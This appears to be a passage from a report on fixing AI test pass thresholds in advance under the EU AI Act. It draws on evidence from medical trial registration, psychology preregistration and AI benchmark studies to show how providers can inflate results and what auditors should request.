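Repeating a test does harm only if the provider leaves out the failed attempts. Reported together, five tests of 200 cases amount to one test of 1,000, and the detector has only a 3% chance of reaching 90% across all of them.

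A provider with a single set of results can get a similar effect by choosing the pass threshold after seeing them. If it lowers the threshold to 85% whenever the detector scores below 90%, the same detector passes about 92% of the time.

A provider can also raise its chance of passing by switching metrics after seeing the results. Suppose it also tests 200 healthy people, and the detector's true rate of clearing healthy people is 88%. If the provider reports whichever figure reaches 90%, its chance of passing rises from 23% to 40%. Switching between metrics calculated on the same cases helps less, because they tend to rise and fall together.

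A provider is even more likely to find a favorable result by chance in subgroups, because results vary more in small samples. If the 200 melanomas come from four groups of 50 patients, the chance that the detector reaches 90% in at least one group is about 90%. The provider could then advertise the detector for that group, although it works no better in that group than in the others.

### Choosing the decision threshold on the test data

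A provider can also get a better test result by adjusting the decision threshold until the system does well on the test cases. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this practice on a depression questionnaire in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The questionnaire counts patients as possibly depressed if they reach a set score, much as a CV-sorting tool puts forward anyone above its decision threshold.

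The researchers pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies and treated them as a complete population, so they knew the true detection rate. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. In each sample, they picked the score that best separated people with depression from those without it, and calculated the detection rate at that score.

The share of depressed people correctly identified came out too high, by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 4.9 points in samples of 200. The share of healthy people correctly cleared stayed within one point of the true value, probably because each sample contained far more healthy people than depressed ones.

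This is good evidence about cause, because the researchers knew the right answer and could isolate the effect of choosing the score on the same data. The sample sizes are also realistic. An earlier review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, which Levis and colleagues cite, found a median of 194 participants, of whom only about 20 had depression.

### What happened when medical trials had to register

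In the United States, researchers register clinical trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that opened in 2000. They have to name the primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by one US government institute.

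Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the data, about half of the 25 trials could have reported a success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

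That makes registration a plausible explanation, but the study can't show that registration caused the fall. All the registered trials are recent, so another change around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a move from placebos to tougher comparisons, because about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods. They accept that ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and that the institute became more involved in running its trials.

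The study also counts a trial as registered if it registered before publication, even if the trial had already begun. It lists 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before 2000, when the database didn't yet exist. Many of them probably registered after they had begun, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing plans at the start.

Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015, comparing the outcomes in each article with those in the pre-trial protocol or registry entry.

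Undeclared discrepancies appeared in 58 trials (87%). Thirteen trials failed to report at least one primary outcome anywhere, though most discrepancies were less serious than that. Researchers correctly reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes, and added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline that forbids this.

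The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the letters they received.

COMPare had no group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration improved reporting. The team also didn't judge whether the switches changed any trial's conclusion, but an earlier review that they cite found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials where researchers could check. COMPare does show that publishing a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it, even in journals whose editors have promised to enforce it.

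### Mixed results in psychology

The largest difference in psychology comes from registered reports, articles that a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the researchers collect data. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared the first hypotheses in published registered reports with those in 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles, according to van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*.

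Registered reports differ from standard papers in more than having a fixed plan. The journal has already agreed to publish, so editors and researchers have no reason to withhold a disappointing result. Reviewers have also improved the design, and researchers may choose this route for hypotheses they already doubt. The 44% figure doesn't separate these effects, and the 96% is probably a little high because Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support.

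Van den Akker and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of preregistration by leaving out registered reports. They matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. In the preregistered studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in the others, so there was no sign that preregistration had reduced false positives. The preregistered studies had larger samples, though, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

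This result counts against the view that registering a plan is enough, but it isn't decisive. The comparison used the planned hypotheses from the preregistered studies but had to use nearly every statistical result from the others, including minor ones that authors had less reason to manipulate. Researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't, for example by being more careful to begin with.

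The difference may lie in whether anyone reviews the plan. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a registry for parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to almost all of them, and publish the final version where the researchers can't alter or withdraw it. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in studies from this registry, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) in unregistered studies from the same journals.

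Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists think there is nothing to find. If they are right, almost every positive result is false, and a method that prevents false positives should sharply reduce the share of positive results. The share did fall sharply, but 16% is still well above the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce under the usual standard of statistical significance.

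Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries work only when they involve scrutiny and openness. That fits the evidence, but it rests on comparing studies from different fields. Submission to the registry was also voluntary, and some registered studies never reported a result. Watt helped to found the registry, so an independent replication would be useful.

The clearest differences appeared in studies where someone other than the researchers had read the plan and could later compare it with the results. An AI provider that only records its thresholds in a dated file on its own server may therefore do little to make its test results more trustworthy.

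### How to change a plan without spoiling the test

Medical researchers can correct a bad plan after a trial has started. CONSORT allows them to change an outcome if they report the change and give the reason, and COMPare counted such changes as correct reporting. Goldacre and colleagues also added two outcomes at the end of their own study and said that neither was in the original protocol.

The timing of a change to the analysis plan matters more than whether there is a change. In a blinded trial, the researchers don't know which patients are getting the treatment. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, lets them revise the plan after looking at the blinded data, as long as they finalise it before anyone reveals which patients got the treatment. They can learn that a measurement is unreliable or that many values are missing, but they can't yet know which choice of analysis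 would favour the treatment.

A provider can do the same by inspecting its test data before the system scores them. Suppose ten of the 200 melanoma photographs are too blurred to use, and the detector finds 172 of the other 190. Its detection rate is 90.5% if the provider drops the blurred photographs, which is a pass, and 86% if it counts them as missed, which is a fail. Either rule may be reasonable, depending on whether a doctor could retake the picture, but the provider can choose between them fairly only before it sees the detector's results.

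Adaptive designs go further and let researchers change a trial in response to unblinded results, under rules written beforehand. Researchers may stop the trial early, drop a dose that isn't working or recruit more patients. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, one of the two later trials that found a benefit was on preventing repeat blood clots, and it stopped early because the treatment was already working.

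Every extra look at the results adds another chance of passing by luck. If the provider of the melanoma detector checks the results after 100 cases, stops the test if the detector has found at least 90, and otherwise continues to 200, the chance of a false pass rises from 23% to 39%. Trial statisticians compensate by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks, so the overall risk stays within a limit they set at the start.

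US regulators apply a similar idea to AI in medical devices. A change in the law in December 2022 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) express power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The testing part includes the performance an updated version must reach.

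If a manufacturer retrains a hospital's scan-reading software on new data and the updated version meets those criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If the update fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Nor can the manufacturer change the threshold so that the update passes, because the threshold is part of what the FDA authorised.

The EU AI Act has a similar arrangement for planned changes, but no outside body has to approve the plan for a recruitment tool. The American system provides the outside review that seems to matter in psychology, at least for planned changes to one class of product.

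### How far a score can move in AI tests

AI developers can repeat a test far more cheaply than a hospital can repeat a trial, so they have more opportunities to choose which result to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The site let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

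In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, compared with 50% if their ratings were equal. The researchers then entered several private versions on the real site and found that the best score rose there too, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical. Many people used this ranking to compare models, and it was subject to the same effect as reporting the best of five tests of the melanoma detector.

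Developers of AI methods can also change a ranking without repeating any test. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalyses a published comparison of methods on real data sets and shows that the methods' ranking varies with choices about design and analysis. Even researchers with no method of their own to promote could see the results and then choose the ranking they prefer.

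The widest variation appears in Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, which asks whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting a number they have just seen pull their estimates towards it. Vaccaro ran every combination of nine models, three versions of the background instructions, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting it, five questions, and two rules for handling extreme answers:

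9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

A score of 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below 0, where the anchor number pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies and report a consistent human-like bias, or make another reasonable selection and report none.

The range overstates the problem for a provider testing one product, because some of the variation comes from real differences between models, and the provider sells a particular system with particular instructions. The experiment also measured a psychological bias rather than accuracy. But a provider that tries ten wordings of its recruitment tool's instructions and keeps the one that scores best on the test applicants is making the same kind of selection, so it needs new applicants for the final test.

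### What an AI test plan has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a form for preregistering such experiments. Researchers enter the exact model version, the full text of the instructions, the settings that control randomness, the number of retries and how they will handle refusals. If another AI model grades the answers, they also specify that model and its instructions. They state which analyses will test a hypothesis and which are exploratory, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

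The rule for counting refusals is easy to overlook. If a recruitment tool returns no score for some qualified applicants, its detection rate depends on whether the provider counts them as missed. The same is true of people who withdraw from a real-world test. A plan that requires only "a detection rate of at least 90%" lets the provider decide how to count these cases after the test.

The form also covers earlier trials: how many versions of the instructions the researchers tried, which models they used, and whether the early results influenced the hypothesis. Without this information, a registered set-up could look neutral even if it was the only one of fifteen that worked.

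Some evaluations measure people as well as software. For example, a provider might randomly assign recruiters to work with or without its tool to see whether it improves their decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. Under these guidelines, researchers should register their plan with a full version history and report every departure from it. They should judge both groups by registered criteria and name in advance any subgroups they will compare. If they have to change a metric during the trial, they should report the original analysis alongside the new one.

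The guidelines also suggest a stricter standard of evidence for new claims, under which chance would produce the result less than 0.5% of the time instead of the usual 5%. They warn that registering a plan without disclosing the outcomes gives weak protection against selective reporting, and COMPare found the same in medicine.

Neither proposal has been tested in practice. Vaccaro shows that the results can vary, but doesn't show that the form makes them more reliable, and according to the guidelines themselves, nobody has measured whether following them improves research. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, also fixes the criteria for judging a set of approval checks for AI developers before trying the checks out, but hasn't reported any results.

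Preregistration is still rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that the field's conferences and journals don't require it, and that workshops to promote it attracted few submissions. The case for using it in AI therefore rests on the arithmetic, the evidence that scores can change, and experience in other fields.

### What pre-specification prevents

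Pre-specification deals with choices that a provider makes after seeing the results. It can't repair a test that was poor from the start.

| Problem | Does a plan fixed in advance prevent it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the pass mark after a bad result | Yes, if the plan has a reliable date | Someone who compares the plan with the report |
| Reporting the best of several runs | Only if the plan fixes the number of runs | A record of every run |
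| Picking a favourable metric or subgroup | Yes, if the plan names them | Results for all of them |
| A pass mark that is too low | No | Review of the reasons for it |
| Test cases unlike the people the system will assess | No | Better data |
| Test cases that were also in the training data | No | Checks on where the data came from |
| Invented results | No | Access to the logs, or a new test |

Several objections to fixing thresholds in advance come from the lower half of this table. They describe its limits correctly, but most would apply equally to a threshold a provider chose after the test.

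### The objections

A provider can fix its threshold early and still set it too low. With a pass mark of 80%, the detector that truly finds 88% of melanomas would pass a test of 200 cases more than 99.9% of the time, without any cheating. The provider still has to justify the mark, but fixing it in advance makes the justification easier to judge, because a critic who reads "80%" before the test can dispute the figure on its merits. If the provider first states the figure after a result of 82%, outsiders can't tell whether it chose 80% because it thought that was safe or because the detector would pass.

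A more cunning provider could run the test privately, learn that the detector finds about 88%, and then register a pass mark of 85%. Vaccaro would address this by requiring the history of earlier trials. A dishonest provider could still leave trials out, but it would have to make a false statement that may conflict with the logs, whereas without the requirement it would only have to keep quiet.

The metric may also turn out to be wrong. Suppose a plan judges a recruitment tool only by its detection rate, and the provider then notices that the tool scores well because it puts almost everyone forward. Meeting the plan's threshold would not be a good reason to approve the tool. The provider should add the missing metric, explain why, and report the original result as well, so that readers can see that the change made the test harder to pass. If a change makes the test easier, the provider should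 confirm the result on new applicants before relying on it.

Testing may reveal a hazard that nobody foresaw, such as a tool's tendency to reject people who have taken a career break. Vaccaro, discussing preregistration in general, argues that it allows exploration and only requires researchers to label it. In a safety test, a provider also has much more reason to look for subgroups with favourable results than for ones with unfavourable results, so an unplanned finding against the system still deserves attention.

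Unplanned findings can still be false alarms. If a provider checks 20 groups of 50 people each, and the system's true detection rate is 88% in every group, there is about an even chance that at least one group's measured rate will fall below 80%. The sensible response is to test more people from that group rather than dismiss the finding because it was unplanned, and to hold back the system or warn its users in the meantime if the possible harm is serious.

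Tests also become too easy as models improve. A developer learns little from a 60% threshold once every new model scores 95%. Developers therefore have good reason to replace tests regularly, and a plan can include the rule for doing so. Vaccaro gives the example of researchers who agree beforehand to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. The developer then sets a new threshold before running the harder test on the model it wants to judge. A threshold based on human performance, such as matching the average dermatologist on the same photographs, also lasts longer than a fixed score, because the provider can test both the model and the dermatologists again on new cases.

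Preregistration matters less when an experiment is cheap and outsiders can run it too, because anyone who doubts a result can check it. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". But an applicant can't rerun a recruitment tool on the provider's private test data, and an authority may not have the staff to do so. Low cost also makes it easier for the provider to select a favourable result. At $1 per attempt, the provider could make ten attempts for $10 and have a 92% chance of getting the weak melanoma detector past its pass mark.

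Publishing the code and data has a similar limit. Others can confirm that a given test produces a given score, but they can't tell how many other tests the provider ran and discarded.

The complaint that any single plan is arbitrary is harder to answer. A recruitment tool might pass with one wording of its instructions and fail with another that means the same thing. Fixing one wording in advance prevents the provider from searching for one that passes, but the result still applies only to that wording. Vaccaro suggests registering a range of set-ups together with a rule for combining their results. For example, the provider could register five wordings and require the tool to pass with all of them. This takes more testing and is stricter, so it makes most sense where users can change the instructions themselves.

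Finally, preregistration takes time and can become a formality. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said it increased their stress and lengthened their projects, but still recommended it overall. A provider that has already designed its test should need much less time to write down the metrics, the threshold and the rule for passing, though a plan that covers every exclusion and retry takes considerable effort.

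The risk that setting thresholds in advance becomes a formality is the more serious half of this objection, because the evidence supports it. Researchers registered outcomes for their trials and then reported different ones, and ordinary preregistration in psychology made no measurable difference to the share of positive results. The expense comes from checking, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours for each trial. Nobody could do that for every test a provider runs during development, but the provider relies on far fewer tests to show compliance. Paying someone else for a day to compare the plan with the results is a modest expense for a product that may screen thousands of job applicants.

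## What should auditors and regulators ask to see?

For most high-risk systems, only the provider's own staff compare the test plan with the results before the system goes on sale. An outsider usually makes that comparison later, from whatever records the provider kept. Auditors therefore need records that show when the provider chose its pass mark, and the power to see them.

### Who sees the evidence, and when

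Under Annex VI (internal control), the provider's own staff check everything, including whether post-market monitoring matches the technical documentation. The annex doesn't require different people to run a test and approve its report, though a careful firm would separate the two jobs.

Annex VII applies when a notified body carries out the assessment. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the notified body can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out its own. It has the same powers over AI in Annex I products, such as surgical robots, when the law covering the product requires a notified body to assess the product.

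Market surveillance authorities usually become involved after the sale, for example when a provider reports a serious incident, which it must do within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a recruitment tool can count.

| Reviewer | When | Documents and data | Code or model | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
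| Provider (Annex VI) | Before the sale | Everything it holds | Everything it holds | Decides for itself |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Before the sale, then in periodic audits | Technical and quality management documentation; all data sets, where necessary | The trained model, if all other reasonable checks have failed | Can order them, and must run its own if dissatisfied |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Usually after the sale | Documentation and all data sets, where necessary | Source code, if necessary and if other checks have failed | No express power in Article 74 to order them |

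Article 74 implies that authorities can test a system, because they may demand source code only after testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. They can also carry out inspections under the EU's general market surveillance law.

National bodies that enforce equality law can also see the documentation. Under the 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider if it doesn't already have it. A private auditor has none of these powers and sees only what its contract allows, so an employer that wants its own auditor to examine a recruitment tool should include access to the test plan and logs in the purchase agreement.

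Systems in seven Annex III areas can be sold without an outside check: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. This includes tools that help officials examine asylum claims. The Commission can extend Annex VII's outside review to these areas, but it must consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

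Providers of biometric systems and some Annex I products can also avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards, but in late 2026 too few standards existed for them to do so.

### Three things an auditor could expect

Auditors and regulators could expect providers to preregister their tests by lodging the plan with a public registry or a trusted third party beforehand. This gives the plan a date that outsiders can verify and prevents anyone at the company from changing the pass mark unnoticed. If the registry also shows plans that never led to a reported result, an auditor can ask what happened to those tests. In psychology, the clearest differences between preregistered and other studies appeared where outsiders had read the plan in advance.

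A public plan could reveal trade secrets, such as where the provider gets its test data or which weaknesses it is worried about. The provider can avoid this by publishing only a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a threshold from 90% to 88% would produce a different hash, so an auditor who later receives the plan can confirm that it is the original by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the published one. Calculating a hash takes seconds, so nearly all the work for a small firm is in writing the plan.

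Even with hashes, a provider could publish ten of them, for plans with pass marks from 81% to 90%, and later reveal whichever plan fits the result. The auditor should therefore ask for every plan the provider lodged for that test. Preregistration also can't rule out an earlier private test. The Act doesn't require preregistration for ordinary tests, so an authority can recommend it but has no clear basis for insisting on it.

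A second option is to ask for a dated internal plan with a record of every amendment. This has a stronger legal basis, because on the stricter reading of Article 9(8) the documentation must show that the threshold was set before testing. The plan stays inside the company unless authorities obtain it, and they must keep it confidential. A start-up that already uses version control for its code can store the plan there at little extra cost.

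An auditor could use an internal plan to detect whether someone changed a pass mark after a bad result, provided the dates are reliable. In Git, the most widely used version control software, the date on a change comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. The server's record of when the file arrived is better evidence, and a published hash is better still.

The third option is to let the provider justify its threshold after the test. Its defenders can argue that a rejected applicant cares how often the tool makes mistakes, not when the provider set its 90% threshold. An auditor with the complete results can ignore that threshold and apply a better one. Such a review can also catch a threshold that was too low from the start. The Act already requires some of this reasoning when judging residual risk.

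Justification after the fact is the least burdensome option for the provider and keeps test plans out of public view, but it works only if the auditor sees every run. If a provider tests a weak system five times and explains only the run that passed, the explanation may look sound. The authority also has more work to do, because it must reconstruct choices that the provider could have written down in a few lines.

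For an ordinary test, an auditor should insist on the dated internal plan and ask for the later reasoning. Publishing a hash of the plan takes little extra work and is most useful for systems that no outsider checks before sale.

Small firms can fairly object to the amount of paperwork. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested software that turns the Act into a list of requirements for a particular system. It produced 126 requirements for an open-source tool that ranks job applicants. Five AI ethics experts checked a sample of 37 requirements for this tool and a medical one, and most rated nearly all of the sample correct. The study doesn't measure the cost of compliance, but few small firms could work through such a list quickly.

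A test plan is a small part of that work. The amended Article 17 requires quality management to be proportionate to the firm's size, while keeping the rigour needed for compliance. A five-person company could reasonably use a shared document with a reliable edit history instead of expensive compliance software, but its size wouldn't excuse having no record of when it chose the pass mark.

### Evidence that the threshold came first

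No single document proves the order of events, so an auditor should ask for several records and compare their dates.

| Evidence | What to request | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A plan dated before the test | The version history from the server, not just the final document | Prior thresholds: required on the stricter reading of Article 9(8). Proof of the date: by inference from Article 11. Version control: good practice |
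| Test data kept from the developers | A log of who opened the data and when | Independent evaluation: part of the Act's definition of testing data. Keeping developers away from the data: by inference. An access log: good practice |
| A count of all runs, including failures | Test logs, all signed reports and a numbered list of runs | Logs and reports: required by Annex IV. A complete count: by inference |
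| A reason for each threshold | A note written when the provider chose it | A suitable threshold: required by Article 9(8). A written reason: by inference from Article 11 |
| A rule for uncertainty | The formula, the confidence level and the groups it covers | Good practice |
| A log separating exploratory from confirming tests | The purpose of each run, recorded before it started, and every change to the plan | Changes to the system: required by Annex IV. Changes to the plan and labels for the runs: good practice |

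The access log provides a second date, the day someone first opened the test data. If the plan reached the server on 20 February and nobody opened the test data until 1 March, the plan came first, even if its own date is open to doubt. Independent evaluation is hard if the developers have worked with the same cases for months. A firm with three developers could ask a customer or an outside adviser to hold the data until the plan is final.

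Counting test runs is harder because a provider can delete logs, but invoices can help. If a recruitment tool sends each CV separately to another company's language model, one test on 1,000 applicants needs at least 1,000 requests. If the provider was billed for 6,000 that week, the auditor should ask about the other 5,000. They don't prove there was a hidden test, since developers may have been fixing a fault.

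The Act has a rule against trying several assessors at once. A provider that applies to a notified body must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another one. The Act doesn't require a similar declaration for test runs, but an auditor could ask a manager to sign one, so that a manager who had hidden a run would have to lie in writing. The declaration could read, "We ran this version on these test data three times, and all three results are in the file."

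The rule for handling uncertainty in test results has the weakest legal basis, since Article 9(8) doesn't prescribe one. An auditor should still ask for it, because it can determine whether a borderline result passes.

Each exploratory test needs only one line in the log, but developers must label a test as confirming before it starts. Otherwise, they can wait for the results and label only the passing tests as confirming, dismissing any failures as exploratory.

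### A pass mark lowered after a failed run

The first version of the recruitment tool found 92% of qualified applicants. Suppose the provider then replaces the language model and tests the new version. The test plan, approved in January, requires a detection rate of at least 90%, with the whole 95% confidence interval above 90%. On 3 March the new version finds 890 of 1,000 qualified applicants, so it fails. On 5 March someone changes the pass mark in the plan to 88%, and the final report records a pass.

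The auditor should first repeat the calculation. The detection rate is 89%, but the interval runs from 87.1% to 90.9%, so the tool fails at 88% too, unless the provider also dropped the rule about the interval. The auditor should ask whether and when the provider dropped that rule.

The auditor should then ask who changed the pass mark, whether they had seen the result, what reason they recorded that day and who approved the change. The auditor should also request every run since January, all other edits to the plan and the results for each age group. The provider's past changes matter too, because a provider that has only ever lowered its pass marks, and only after failures, is probably fitting them to the results.

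The provider also has to explain why it chose 88%. At that threshold, the tool can miss 1,200 of every 10,000 qualified applicants, compared with 1,000 at 90%. A good explanation would justify the 200 additional wrongful rejections.

The March run could count as a test against 88% only if the provider had chosen that figure before 3 March. For example, signed minutes from January might show that managers approved 88% and someone typed 90% into the plan by mistake. The auditor should look for a copy that the provider couldn't easily backdate, such as one it emailed to a customer at the time. The tool would still have to meet the rule about the interval.

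Other answers could justify a lower pass mark for the next test but not for the March run. The provider might have changed the product so that a recruiter reads every rejected application. A lower detection rate may then be acceptable, if employers do carry out that review, because applicants the tool wrongly rejects get a second chance. Or the provider might have learned that ordinary recruiters, working at their usual speed, pick out only 85% of the applicants whom a careful panel judged qualified. In either case, the provider should keep the failed result in the file, record the reason for the new mark and test the tool on new applicants. If the tool found 89% again, the test would need about 3,800 qualified applicants to bring the whole interval above 88%.

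Complaints about the test data need particular care. Suppose recruiters recheck the 110 applicants the tool missed and decide that 35 of them weren't qualified after all. The detection rate rises to 890 out of 965, or 92%, and the tool passes even under the original rule. But the recruiters didn't look for the same mistake among the 890 applicants the tool found. To correct the labels fairly, they would have to judge all 1,000 again without knowing which the tool had found.

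Neither a launch date nor the fact that competing tools find only 87% would justify the change. The interval includes 90%, so the tool might meet the original mark, but that wouldn't justify the change either. The plan required the provider to show that the rate was above 90%, and an interval that starts at 87.1% doesn't show that.

If the provider has no acceptable answer, the March run does not show compliance under the stricter reading of Article 9(8), even if 88% would have been a suitable pass mark. No notified body assesses recruitment tools, so the provider's own reviewer should stop the sale. Otherwise, a market surveillance authority may discover the problem only after employers have used the tool to reject people.

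### What Evaluation Cards ask

Auditors can take some of their questions from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public system for reporting AI test results and a checklist based on a review of 52 papers. The checklist covers preregistration at two stages. Before building a test, its developers should state what it will measure and how they will choose the tasks. After building the test but before running it, they should commit to their methods and decision criteria.

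At the second stage of the checklist, evaluators state which thresholds and decision rules they specified in advance, which deviations they allow, and what performance they expected. Later questions cover timestamps and reasons for any departure from the plan, and whether the evaluators tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. If the plan isn't public, they can point to a hash of it. Truthful answers from the provider would reveal most of what happened between 3 and 5 March.

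When Reuel and colleagues applied their system to public results on 635 benchmarks, 0.0% had an entry in the field for a preregistration link. Some tests may still have been preregistered, because the system collects its data mostly from existing sources, which may not record such links, and its designers deliberately left commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. The results also come from public tests of AI models rather than compliance tests of products such as recruitment tools. Still, an auditor who asks for a preregistration should expect that many developers never made one.

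The cards have no pass or fail grade, and the checklist is still a proposal that experts are commenting on. An authority could use the checklist's questions but couldn't treat a missing answer as a breach of the Act.

### Do the reviewers have enough time and staff?

Member states were late in setting up their authorities, which was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. Buscemi and colleagues describe member states as unevenly prepared, and partly blame the lack of concrete ways to check the Act's requirements. They also list the gradual designation of notified bodies as a source of uncertainty. These accounts show that capacity is a problem, but they don't show how many more qualified reviewers are needed.

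The 2026 amendment is meant to speed up designation by letting bodies that already assess products such as medical devices use a single application where the product's own law provides for one. Their existing status allows them to assess AI in those products in the meantime, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble published by the Council of the EU, this interim power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the Annex I rules take effect. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Manufacturers need to know which reading is right, because too few designated bodies could mean a long wait for an assessment.

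The preamble also urges the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it gives no number and leaves funding to the normal budget process. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the national market surveillance authority acts as the notified body whenever Annex VII applies, so it may later have to investigate a system it approved.

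The COMPare team in medicine compared plans with results, and its longest checks took a working day each. At that rate, an inspector with 200 working days a year could compare at most 200 plans, which would leave no time to rerun a test or question a provider.

Authorities should therefore start with the plan's version history, the list of runs and the final test report. An inspector can quickly compare the dates and would notice a pass mark that changed two days after a failed run. Authorities can then focus their requests for full data sets, and their own tests, on files where the dates are inconsistent or where a mistake could do the most harm.
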